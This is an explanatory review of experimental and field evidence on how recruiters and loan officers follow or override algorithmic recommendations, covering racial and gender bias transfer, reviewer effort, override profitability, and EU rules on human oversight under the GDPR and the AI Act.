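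Participants nevertheless trusted the expert more, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, even when the advice was wrong. Gaube's radiologists showed a similar gap between their opinion of advice and their use of it. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's participants rated the algorithm's wrong advice 6.5 out of 9 for trustworthiness and its right advice 6.6, so most of them probably never noticed the errors. The two researchers, however, describe recruiters who considered the wrong advice unreliable and followed it anyway.

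The experiment can't show that an algorithm has more authority over recruiters than an expert does, because the two kinds of advice differed in form. The algorithm produced a ranking, which participants also had to produce, so they could simply copy it. The agency head's remarks presumably took more interpreting. Both sources also came with some status, since the agency head had worked with the company before and the researchers described HR Predict as using the latest developments in AI. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would need to show everyone the same ranking and change only the name above it.

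The same figures show that recruiters advised by an algorithm can do much worse than the algorithm alone. If the algorithm were right on 75% of pairs, recruiters who saw its advice would choose the stronger applicant on about 69% of those pairs and 45% of the rest, or 63% overall. Recruiters without advice did about as well, at 64%. This estimate is rough, partly because the benefit of correct advice was too small to be statistically significant.

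Among recruiters who saw wrong algorithmic advice, the more experienced were if anything more likely to follow it, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. Those who rated their own assessment above the algorithm's were also more likely to follow the wrong advice, and conscientious recruiters were less likely to. These results come from an exploratory analysis of ten possible predictors, so they need checking in a new sample. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that people learn little about algorithms from ordinary recruitment, which seems plausible, since 63% of their participants had never used such a system.

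### When the applicants are equally good

The French recruiters were choosing between a better and a worse applicant, so they could make a definite mistake. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) instead used equally qualified applicants of different races to test whether reviewers would pass on an AI's racial bias. The 528 participants were Americans recruited online, many with little or no hiring experience.

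In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. All were men, and their names and memberships in student and ethnic associations indicated their race. The results cover the 1,526 scenarios left after the researchers removed those in which someone chose the unqualified applicant and others affected by an error in how often the AI recommended each group.

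Participants had to fill three places from four qualified applicants, two from each of two racial groups, so they had to choose both applicants from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often both White applicants were chosen. They simulated the AI's recommendations. In the "moderate" condition, they copied the bias that three real language models had shown when ranking similar résumés. In the "severe" condition, the AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other.

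The paper distinguishes high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, from low-status ones, such as housekeeper. "Status" here means the job's pay and standing, not the adviser's status. The first column of figures below gives the results for high-status jobs, and the other two are calculated from it.

| AI's recommendations | Probability of choosing two White applicants | Chance of an interview for each White applicant | Chance for each non-White applicant |
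|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 75% | 75% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 0.75 | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Severely favour White applicants | 0.90 | 95% | 55% |
| Moderately favour non-White applicants | 0.25 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Severely favour non-White applicants | 0.09 | 55% | 95% |

Without an AI, race made almost no difference to an applicant's chance of an interview. With a severely biased AI, a qualified White applicant was nearly certain to get an interview, while an equally qualified non-White applicant had little better than an even chance. Under moderate bias, the AI favoured White applicants for these jobs about 74% of the time on average and participants did so 75% of the time, so human review removed none of the bias.

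Tiredness or carelessness in the later scenarios can't be the main explanation, even though participants always did the scenario without an AI first. The later scenarios also included a neutral AI that recommended one applicant from each group, and with that AI the probability was again 0.49.

Even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were 45% less likely to choose two White applicants for a high-status job when it recommended only non-White applicants. Those who called the recommendations unimportant seem to have resisted severe bias only when it matched the stereotype that White people hold high-status jobs and others hold low-status ones. Their choices changed by 4% on average in that case, but by 49% when the bias contradicted the stereotype. They may have recognised the familiar bias and missed the unfamiliar one, though this analysis was also exploratory.

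Wilson and colleagues also had everyone take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status, by timing how quickly people sort words and pictures. People who took the test before choosing applicants favoured Black and Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs more than people who took it afterwards. They report an effect of about 13%.

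That figure reflects a trend, because the effect of the test's timing differed significantly between high- and low-status jobs, but no comparison between particular groups was statistically significant. People's test scores didn't help predict their choices either. Among participants comparing White and Asian applicants, the main change was that those who took the test first favoured Asian applicants less for low-status jobs. This counts as a less stereotyped choice, but employers are unlikely to want this result from bias training. The reported effect also didn't depend significantly on what the AI recommended, so it is weak evidence that the test helps people resist a biased AI in particular.

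### Professionals who mostly ignored the grades

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a very different result in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment on lending and hiring. Its 1,411 participants worked in HR or banking, and each compared 12 pairs of applicants. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI, and some had a "generic" AI that the researchers described as possibly discriminatory.

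The AI graded the applicants in each pair. Even when their grades were two apart, participants chose the applicant the AI favoured only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If we assume that people either copied the AI or chose without regard to it, they copied it in about one pair in ten. By the same calculation, participants copied Wilson's severely biased AI in about eight scenarios in ten.

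The Joint Research Centre's researchers call this algorithm aversion, but a low rate of agreement doesn't show that the AI's advice was better than the participants' judgement. A banker may be sensible to disregard grades from a system that comes with a warning.

The generic AI nevertheless shifted choices against women. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a slight influence that always pushes the same way adds up. Suppose reviewers copy the AI in one pair out of ten, and otherwise choose men and women equally often. If the AI favours the man in 70% of mixed pairs, the share of men chosen is

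$$0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.52.$$

Over 10,000 decisions, 200 women would lose a job or a loan to a man because of the AI. An auditor who looked only at how often reviewers agreed with the system would see a great deal of independent judgement.

Participants followed the generic AI about as readily as the fair one, so the warning didn't make them more selective. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, however, information about a system's errors did reduce automation bias. Perhaps a general statement that a system may discriminate does little to help someone looking at one pair of applicants, because they still can't tell which grades to distrust.

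### Why one group followed and the other did not

When two applicants are equally good, a reviewer has no reason to prefer either, so even weak advice can decide her choice. She also sees no harm in following it, since both are qualified. In Wilson's experiment, the AI was in effect a tie-breaker. The Joint Research Centre's participants compared applicants whose profiles gave them more reasons to prefer one, so a banker who preferred one applicant's income history, for example, could choose without the AI.

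A simple model gives some idea of how much this can explain. Suppose a reviewer's own preference between two applicants varies from pair to pair, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an average of zero, and has nothing to do with which of them the AI favours. If the AI's backing is worth an amount $b$ to her, she chooses its favourite with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right),$$

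where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 0.90 requires $b$ to be about 1.3 times $\sigma$, and a probability of 0.55 requires it to be about 0.13 times $\sigma$. If people gave the advice equal weight in both experiments, the professionals' own preferences would have had to vary ten times as much as those of Wilson's participants.

That seems like a lot. The model is crude, and Wilson's participants chose three people out of five instead of one out of two, but the closeness of the applicants probably doesn't explain everything. The professionals may have given the advice less weight.

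Several things could explain the difference. The professionals had experience judging job or loan applicants, and some of them had read that the AI might discriminate. Wilson's participants earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work whichever applicants they chose, and had under a minute for each résumé. They saw a plain recommendation beside an applicant's name, whereas the professionals saw grades that they had to compare. Because payment, display and time limits all differed between the two experiments, we can't tell which mattered most.

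These experiments don't show whether an authority cue makes reviewers accept wrong advice, because neither varied such a cue by itself. Wilson's experiment didn't vary whether participants saw a title or endorsement for the AI. The Joint Research Centre changed both the description of its AI and the advice it gave, so either change could explain a difference between the "fair" and "generic" groups.

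### Correcting the scores without seeing the bias

A reviewer could in principle notice that a system is biased and correct for it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, tested how often people do this. They asked 260 German-speaking participants, nearly half of them students, to try out a hiring algorithm for two technology jobs. For each job, participants saw eight applicants with scores out of 100, which they could change with a slider. They then saw the two applicants the algorithm finally chose and said whether they were satisfied.

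For half the participants, the algorithm scored applicants with Turkish names about 10% lower than equally qualified German applicants and never selected them at the end. When the researchers asked afterwards whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants, 54 of the 130 people who had used the biased version said that it had, so about 60% missed the bias.

The true figure may be worse, because 15 of the 130 people who had used the unbiased version also reported a bias toward Germans. If people who hadn't seen the bias guessed "yes" at that rate in both groups, only about a third of those who used the biased version detected it.

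And yet the people with the biased algorithm made larger corrections to the scores than those with the unbiased one. Overall, participants raised the Turkish applicants' scores and lowered the Germans', although the difference was small and some did the opposite. Those who made larger corrections were no more likely to report the bias. Apparently, some people saw that one applicant's score was too low for his qualifications and fixed it, but didn't notice the pattern across applicants.

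Reviewers could face this difficulty in practice. A reviewer who sees 20 pairs of applicants, each with one man and one woman, might find that the AI favours the man in 14 of them. A fair AI would favour the man in 14 or more of the 20 pairs about 6% of the time, so she would be rash to accuse it of bias. If her employer found the same proportion across 2,000 pairs from all its reviewers, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Individual reviewers are therefore poorly placed to detect discrimination, because they have the least data.

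Prejudice may also affect who reports the bias. Participants with more negative feelings about Turkish people were less likely to report it, but the correlation was weak (0.18), and two other measures of attitude showed no significant link. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach connect this with "selective adherence", the idea that people accept an algorithm's advice mainly when it fits their stereotypes. If that's right, a biased reviewer and a biased algorithm are a particularly bad combination, because the reviewer would mainly correct errors that conflict with her own stereotypes.

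Most of these participants had no experience in HR. On the other hand, the researchers had asked them to test the algorithm, which probably made them more critical of it than a recruiter with a vacancy to fill.

### How far a score moves a rating

In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) asked 1,191 people in Britain to write short job applications and decide whether to enter a competition for a single position. Fewer entered when OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than a person, would score the applications. The share who entered fell from 33.4% to 28.8% among women and from 33.1% to 29.9% among men. Using AI may therefore change which applicants a reviewer sees, before anyone makes a recommendation.

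The researchers also recruited 600 people online to play employers. Each scored four applications from 1 to 10, then saw GPT-4o's scores and could revise their own. Employers earned more if the candidate they ranked highest had done well on an arithmetic test. The averages below combine the paper's figures for applicants who liked competition and those who didn't.

| Average score | Employer alone | GPT-4o alone | Employer after seeing GPT-4o's score |
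|---|---|---|---|
| Male applicants | 6.7 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Female applicants | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

Before seeing GPT-4o's scores, the employers scored men and women almost identically. Afterward, they rated men about half a point lower than women. Their average scores moved toward the AI's by a little over a third of the gap for men and about a third for women, even though every employer had already committed to a score.

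This reading of the table is an inference, since Irlenbusch and colleagues use these scores to study how well applicants predicted their own ratings. It also doesn't show that the employers made a mistake. The AI improved the ratings if the male applicants were worse at arithmetic, but otherwise it introduced a gender gap that the employers hadn't had. The applications were a weak guide to performance in any case, since the correlation between scores and arithmetic results was positive under every arrangement but could be as low as about 0.14. Reviewers with so little information have good reason to welcome a second opinion, though they have little means of checking it.

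The shift of a third isn't directly comparable with the 55% in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, because the two measures are different. An employer who lowers a score from 7 to 6 has partly followed the advice but may still rank the same applicant first. Employers who let reviewers adjust a score could therefore see more influence from an AI than those who ask for a yes or no, even if the same people are hired.

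### A better algorithm and a lazier reviewer

These experiments mostly treat the quality of the AI as fixed, but reviewers may adjust their effort to it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, gave some recruiters algorithmic recommendations, and randomly varied how good the recommendations were.

Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. Those with the worse AI spent more time on the résumés, were less likely to select the recommended applicant automatically, and got better at working with the system over time.

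Such a reversal can happen when reviewers correct more of the less accurate AI's errors. Suppose one AI is right 90% of the time and its reviewer corrects 10% of its errors, while another is right 80% of the time and its reviewer corrects 60%. If neither reviewer overrides a correct recommendation, the first pair is right 91% of the time and the second 92%.

This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which people pay less attention to the evidence when a system is reliable. It also gives reason to doubt that professional experience solves the problem, because Dell'Acqua found that the effect came mainly from experienced recruiters. They could fall back on their own skills when the AI was poor, but apparently didn't bother to use them when it was good.

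The advantage of the worse AI depends on how much extra effort it prompts from recruiters, so this result doesn't mean employers should buy worse software. An AI that was right 99% of the time would beat either of the pairs above without any help. The recruiters also knew they were reviewing résumés for a short, paid assignment. Over several years, someone with a poor system might start ignoring its recommendations altogether.

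### Managers who hire against the test

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that reviewers in real companies accepted too few automated recommendations, rather than too many as in the evidence discussed so far. Their paper *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) examines 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising), and managers remained free to hire whom they liked. These ratings were automated, but the test was not AI in the modern sense.

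After firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. This matters a good deal in jobs that people often leave within months, because the employer has to pay to train each replacement.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li then compared managers who often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available with managers who rarely did. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often hired employees who left sooner. If managers usually overruled the test because an interview told them something it had missed, those employees should have stayed longer. So the overrides were probably mistakes on average, or reflected the managers' biases. This is much closer to algorithm aversion in the strict sense than the Joint Research Centre's 55% is.

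Managers may have hired yellow applicants because the green ones didn't answer the phone, and workplaces with that problem may also lose staff quickly. Firms sometimes passed over a green applicant and then hired them in a later month, which allowed a partial check of this explanation. These applicants still tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them. The comparison also partly avoids the selective labels problem, although the outcomes of applicants who were never hired remain unobserved.

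Length of service is only one measure of a good employee, and the managers weren't randomly assigned to overrule the test more or less often. Some of their overrides may also have been excellent, but outweighed by a larger number of poor ones. Still, these firms would have gained nothing from a campaign to make managers more sceptical of the test. They would have needed to know which overrides came from real information about an applicant and which from a hunch, and a manager who is confident in her hunches may not be able to tell them.

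## Evidence from lending: what loan officers do with scores and overrides

The managers who hired against the test mostly chose employees who left sooner. Loan officers' overrides are easier to judge because the payments on each loan show whether the lender made a profit or a loss. Economists have used payment records to study a large car lender, several hundred suppliers that sell on credit, and a small-business lender in China. People working alone did worse than the machine, but when they could adjust its recommendations, they did somewhat better than the recommendations alone.

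### Who can depart from a score

In the German traffic-light system, more people share the work than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. For *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues interviewed 19 experts about consumer loans of up to about a million euros. Ten worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors and staff from the financial regulator and Schufa, the main German credit bureau, whose scoring led to a ruling by the European Court of Justice.

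| Who | Part in the decision | Power to depart from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | Supplies a score based on data such as missed payments and current loans | Doesn't decide on the loan |
| Bank managers and IT staff | Write and program the rules that produce a green, yellow or red light | Can change the rules for everyone |
| Front-desk adviser | Helps the applicant enter the data and sees the light | Normally follows green and red, but can start a manual process for unusual cases |
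| Risk analyst | Decides the yellow cases | Can decide largely independently of the recommendation |

The manual process gives front-desk advisers more influence than the lights alone would. One adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money would easily cover the gap, but the system would treat him as having no income and reject him, so someone had to overrule it.

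The same freedom can hurt applicants. An adviser recalled colleagues turning down a sound business because the bank had once lost money on another borrower in the same sector. A researcher told interviewers about a lender that will refuse even a consumer loan with good figures if the employee has a bad feeling about it.

Züger and colleagues report that employees may be less willing to use this freedom to depart from a recommendation if a single mistake has serious consequences for them. Bonuses may matter too, since paying staff for loan volume encourages more risk than paying them for accurate forecasts.

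Some staff who used the system every day also mistakenly called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. An analyst who thinks a red light comes from a model trained on millions of loans may give it more weight than she would give a rule her own managers wrote. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because nobody compared the analysts' decisions with the right answers.

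### People and machines working separately

One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which bought loans from more than 4,000 dealerships, introduced an automated underwriting system in 2013. It kept its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application to either an underwriter or the system, which allowed an unusually clean comparison of human and automated judgement. About two million applications led to some 140,000 loans.

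Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the human underwriters' and had a 6.8% lower default rate, both in relative terms. In a 2021 presentation of the work, Jansen and colleagues reported a profit of 26.4% for the human underwriters and 2.7 percentage points more for the machine. The machine's default rate was 1.6 points lower, and its interest rate was 0.44 points higher.

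Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, so an underwriter who offered a lower rate was more likely to win the business. The company restricted high-risk borrowers' access to loans above 125% of the car's value and required a higher rate on those loans. Human underwriters approved many risky borrowers just below that threshold, where they could still offer a lower rate. After three years, the default rate on the machine's loans in that range was eight percentage points, or 38%, lower than on the underwriters' loans.

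According to the abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters and the machine performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters' results fell sharply as loans became riskier and more complex. This weakens the case for the common arrangement in which a machine handles the easy cases and passes the hard ones to a person.

Nobody at this lender reviewed the machine's output, so these results don't show that human review adds nothing. An underwriter who is worse than the machine overall could still catch some of its errors. The profit figures are also averages per loan. A lender that charges more will probably lose some customers to cheaper rivals, so higher profit per loan may not mean higher total profit.

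### Permission to adjust the number

Suppliers often deliver goods and let the customer pay later, which makes them lenders. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 suppliers that subscribed to Credit2B, a company that scores business customers. Its model predicts whether a customer will pay on time, gives a score from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit. The average supplier had over 7,000 customers, so its staff could hardly investigate each one.

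In November 2018, the researchers randomly gave half the suppliers a slider that started at the recommended limit. Users could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. For instance, a credit manager who had heard that a customer was about to win a large contract might raise a $50,000 limit to $70,000. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation.

The slider made it easier for credit managers to depart from the model within their employers' rules, though it gave them no new information about customers. Most suppliers used Credit2B's report to document each credit approval. Some required credit managers to follow the recommended limit strictly, and others required a senior manager's consent for larger departures. Moving the slider changed the limit shown on the report, so the paperwork matched the credit manager's decision even when it departed from the model.

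After the slider became available, the gap between recommended and actual credit grew by 18% more among suppliers that had it than among those that didn't. Some of their earlier agreement with the model therefore seems to have come from company rules rather than a belief that the model was right. But Credit2B also encouraged these suppliers, by email and in a webinar, to use private information, and this may account for some of the change.

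The extra discretion improved their results. Late payments fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it, and their customers' credit scores from another company, Experian, improved by two to three points more. But the gains came from privately held customers with no social media accounts. Costello and colleagues found no clear difference for listed companies or for private ones on social media, presumably because the model already had enough data on them.

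Results were worse for customers that many suppliers were competing for. Suppliers with the slider took on more credit risk with these customers, but their sales orders also grew much more across all customers. A credit manager who offers generous terms to win an order may be making a sensible trade, although it would be a mistake if judged only by a model's predictions of late payment.

These findings cover only two months after the first adjustments, and "default" mostly meant a bill up to 30 days late. Credit2B didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts customers owed. They chose the customer groups based on earlier theory but didn't register them in advance. Suppliers without the slider also had some discretion, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Before it began, actual credit differed from the recommendation by 62% on average.

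### Approving what the AI rejected

At a lender in China's Zhejiang province, loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020, and an AI made them from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought back people to review the AI's decisions. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and competition was pushing it toward borrowers it knew less about.

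*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI used over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve each application and, if so, the amount, interest rate and term. The company then assigned the file at random to an officer, who spent about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the colleague handling the application. The officer made the final decision and had to record the reasons.

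The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans these officers approved, so they can't have been rubber-stamping its rejections. They also made the loans larger, cheaper and longer.

| Average per approved loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan, estimated for the AI) | 12,109 | 13,153 |

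The researchers estimate that the officers' decisions earned about 9% more profit per loan than the AI's would have, mainly because the officers lent more. As a share of the credit limit, profit comes to roughly 9.5% for the AI and 8.1% for the officers, so a lender short of funds might prefer the AI's terms. The officers also reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

Nobody observed what would have happened under the AI's terms, so the AI's profit figure depends on assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that each borrower would have been equally likely to default, and would have borrowed less in proportion to the AI's lower limit. For loans the AI had rejected, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. When they instead assumed that a lower limit would reduce borrowing only if the borrower reached it, the patterns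 they found became much weaker.

Those patterns are about when officers did well. The researchers classified the officers' written comments and compared their contribution to profit across kinds of loan. The table converts some of their estimates into yuan.

| Circumstance | Change in the officer's contribution, per 100,000 yuan borrowed |
|---|---|
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | +460 |
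| Comment explains a lawsuit or an odd cash flow | +440 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1,000 |
| Officer is behind the usual number of approvals | −700 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1,470 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | −480 |
| Officer approves the loan at a peak hour | −230 |

The first two rows concern soft information, which is hard to record in a database. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. The next two rows concern agency problems, where the officer's interests differ from the company's. An officer may be lenient with someone from their home area, or approve a weak application because a meeting-room screen shows that colleagues are ahead.

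The researchers treat the rows about other loans and repeated document requests as signs of algorithm aversion, which is the least convincing part of their analysis. They reason that because the AI is better at complex files, an officer who still changes its terms must be underrating it. But the officer may simply find these files difficult, as the human underwriters at the car lender did.

An officer who asks to see a business licence or a bank statement is checking the evidence, as someone worried about automation bias would want. She may also ask more often when something about the file seems wrong. When the researchers tested all their explanations together, the effect of these requests was no longer statistically significant.

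The peak-hour result could come from either bad overrides or too much agreement. An officer who accepts the AI's terms in full adds nothing and takes nothing away, so her contribution is zero. On average, officers added about 210 yuan per 100,000 borrowed, and the fall of 230 yuan at peak hours brings this close to zero. A tired officer may have made worse changes, or may have left more of the AI's terms alone. By contrast, copying the AI can't explain a fall of 1,000 yuan for borrowers from the officer's home province, because it takes the contribution well below zero. (This is a rough comparison, since the estimates also adjust for the month, the industry and the officer.)

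In July 2024, the company began giving the default rate as much weight as the number of approvals when it evaluated officers. It had previously had no explicit measure of loan quality. After the change, comments about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and the losses on loans to people from the officer's home province were no longer significant. But the losses that the researchers attribute to aversion and fatigue grew. Officers who were more afraid of bad loans may have trusted their own judgement more, including where it was poor. The company also separated its loan approval and sales departments around the same time, so the new evaluation may not explain all of these results.

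### Deciding before the score arrives

In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) tested what happens when reviewers who have never had a score start to receive one. They worked with BancaMia, a Colombian bank that made small loans to businesses without audited accounts. Its loan officers collected the figures themselves. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal.

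A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then discussed each application, typically for under five minutes. The officers had already screened out weak applicants, so committees rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided. In practice, they chose how much to lend and whether to make a decision or defer it. If they couldn't agree, they sent the file to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information. Both steps cost the bank money.

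For four months, a research assistant in each of eight branches randomly assigned applications to one of three procedures as the committee began discussing them. The committee either saw no score, saw the score from the start, or had to make a provisional decision knowing that the score would appear immediately afterwards. The third procedure is a form of decide-first review.

Committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications when they had no score, and that share was 4.6 percentage points lower when they had one. Committees with a score also referred about half as many applications to the regional manager and sent officers back for more information about a quarter less often.

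Most of this improvement did not depend on seeing the score. In the decide-first group, committees made three-quarters of the extra decisions before they saw the score and almost never changed a provisional decision afterwards. Approved amounts and default rates were also much the same whether committees saw the score first or last.

Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score worked mainly by changing the committees' incentives. Members may have been bolder because they could point to the score if a loan went bad. They may also have been more careful not to overstate a friend's creditworthiness when an independent score was about to appear. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The eight branches had fewer defaults and more profitable loans than comparable branches without scores, so committees don't seem to have neglected their own knowledge in favor of the score.

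The unchanged decisions don't prove that loan officers resist wrong advice. BancaMia's score estimated the risk of default but didn't recommend approval or rejection. The model also used the same information that the committee had, so a surprising score would have been fairly rare. The researchers didn't plant any wrong scores, so nobody knows how a committee would have reacted to one.

### An official score as information and as a cue

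A credit score provides information about risk if borrowers with worse scores default more often. BancaMia's score passed that test on loans that its developers hadn't used to build it. Any authority cue would come from the score's context, such as the bureau's name, the bank's approval of the model or a rule that every file must contain the score.

An analyst may give the bank's approved model more weight than a model on trial because she knows it has predicted well, or because she wants to avoid asking her manager to sign off on a decision that departs from it. These reasons are hard to separate in a working bank.

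Gsenger and Strle (2021), in *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion*, discuss how too much or too little trust could affect credit scoring. They draw on existing research and did not run an experiment on loan officers, so their article offers hypotheses about lending. The field evidence supports both concerns. The Chinese officers overrode the AI freely and sometimes badly, while some of the suppliers had been following a model more closely than they would have chosen to.

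None of these lending studies randomly assigned an authority label to the scores or recommendations that loan officers saw. Costello and colleagues randomly varied suppliers' freedom to adjust a score, and Paravisini and Schoar varied whether and when committees received one. The car lender varied who made the decision. The Joint Research Centre's experiment included bankers, but it changed the AI's advice along with its description. The claim that an official label would make loan officers accept wrong scores is therefore an inference from experiments on other people.

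Profit and repayment records can show whether overrides helped on average, provided the researchers have a fair estimate of what would have happened without them. However many loans they cover, they can't show why an officer agreed with the algorithm. For studying automation bias, the most informative files at the Chinese lender would be those of sound applicants whom the AI and the officer both rejected, because in those cases the officer accepted a wrong rejection. Privacy law barred the company from keeping these files. Chen and colleagues reasonably ignore them when estimating what officers add to the AI, because the officer changed nothing.

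An experiment on investment advice comes closer to testing a cue inside a bank, although it studied customers rather than reviewers. For *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank that gave some customers advice from an AI alone and gave others advice that a banker had the final say on. The bankers' involvement did not make the advice worse. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments, but the researchers found that this wasn't because customers thought the advice was better. The banker's presence itself seems to have made the advice more appealing.

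## What the law requires of a human reviewer

A human reviewer's involvement in a decision can determine which legal rules apply. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

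When a lender has a loan officer sign every refusal, Article 22 may still apply, depending on how much the officer actually decides.

### When producing a score is already a decision

The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from Schufa, the German credit bureau. Schufa told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

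But in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The court read Article 22 as setting three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that this calculation is automated. On the third condition, it relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

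The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't know how Schufa calculates its scores.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. If a bureau's clients often lent to people with low scores, its scores might not count as decisions.

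The judgment concerned a bureau and a separate lender, so it doesn't settle what happens when a lender calculates the score itself and has an employee review it. The same reasoning could still apply. If the employee refuses almost everyone with a low score, the score plays the determining role, and a court could treat producing it as the decision. The employee's later signature would then be no defence, because nobody took part in calculating the score. One of the court's reasons is weaker here, since a lender with its own model can explain the score. But if the signature took the case outside Article 22, the applicant would lose the accompanying rights to an explanation and to contest the decision.

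The overall agreement rate is a poor guide here as well. Suppose a loan officer refuses every applicant with a bad score and also turns down 10% of those with good scores. She overrides the model fairly often, yet nobody with a bad score can get a loan. Under the CJEU's reasoning, the most important figure is how often a bad score leads to a refusal.

Even that figure doesn't show how much the score influenced her. Suppose a lender refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its officers would have refused 95 of them from the file alone, the score added only two refusals, but if they would have refused 60, it added 37. The CJEU wrote of a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, which suggests that influence is what matters, but the evidence the court relied on was a refusal rate. A lender whose reviewers nearly always agree with a good model would therefore do well to keep proof that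 they reach their own view of each file.

### What Article 14 requires, and from whom

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee an AI system, but it doesn't require a person to approve each case. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, depends on whether a person takes part in a decision.

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act lists in Annex III. They include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. For life and health insurance, the annex covers risk assessment and pricing but doesn't mention claims, so a private insurer's system that proposes claim denials does not obviously fall under that heading. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to such a denial, and it allows a solely automated decision to use health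 data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

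- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output in any particular case
- stop the system.

The deployer's main duty towards reviewers, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer, and has the duties of each.

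These provisions set no minimum time for reviewing a file and no standard for how many errors a reviewer should catch. Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, which presumably includes deciding how many files each reviewer gets. Article 14 requires two people to verify a result separately when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, but this requirement doesn't cover lending, insurance or hiring decisions.

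Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still have too little time to check each file. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The employer controls much of that context, including targets, deadlines and penalties for overrides. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when a reviewer has recognised the bias. An inspector could easily check whether a bank has trained its analysts, but it would be much harder to check whether they now catch more errors.

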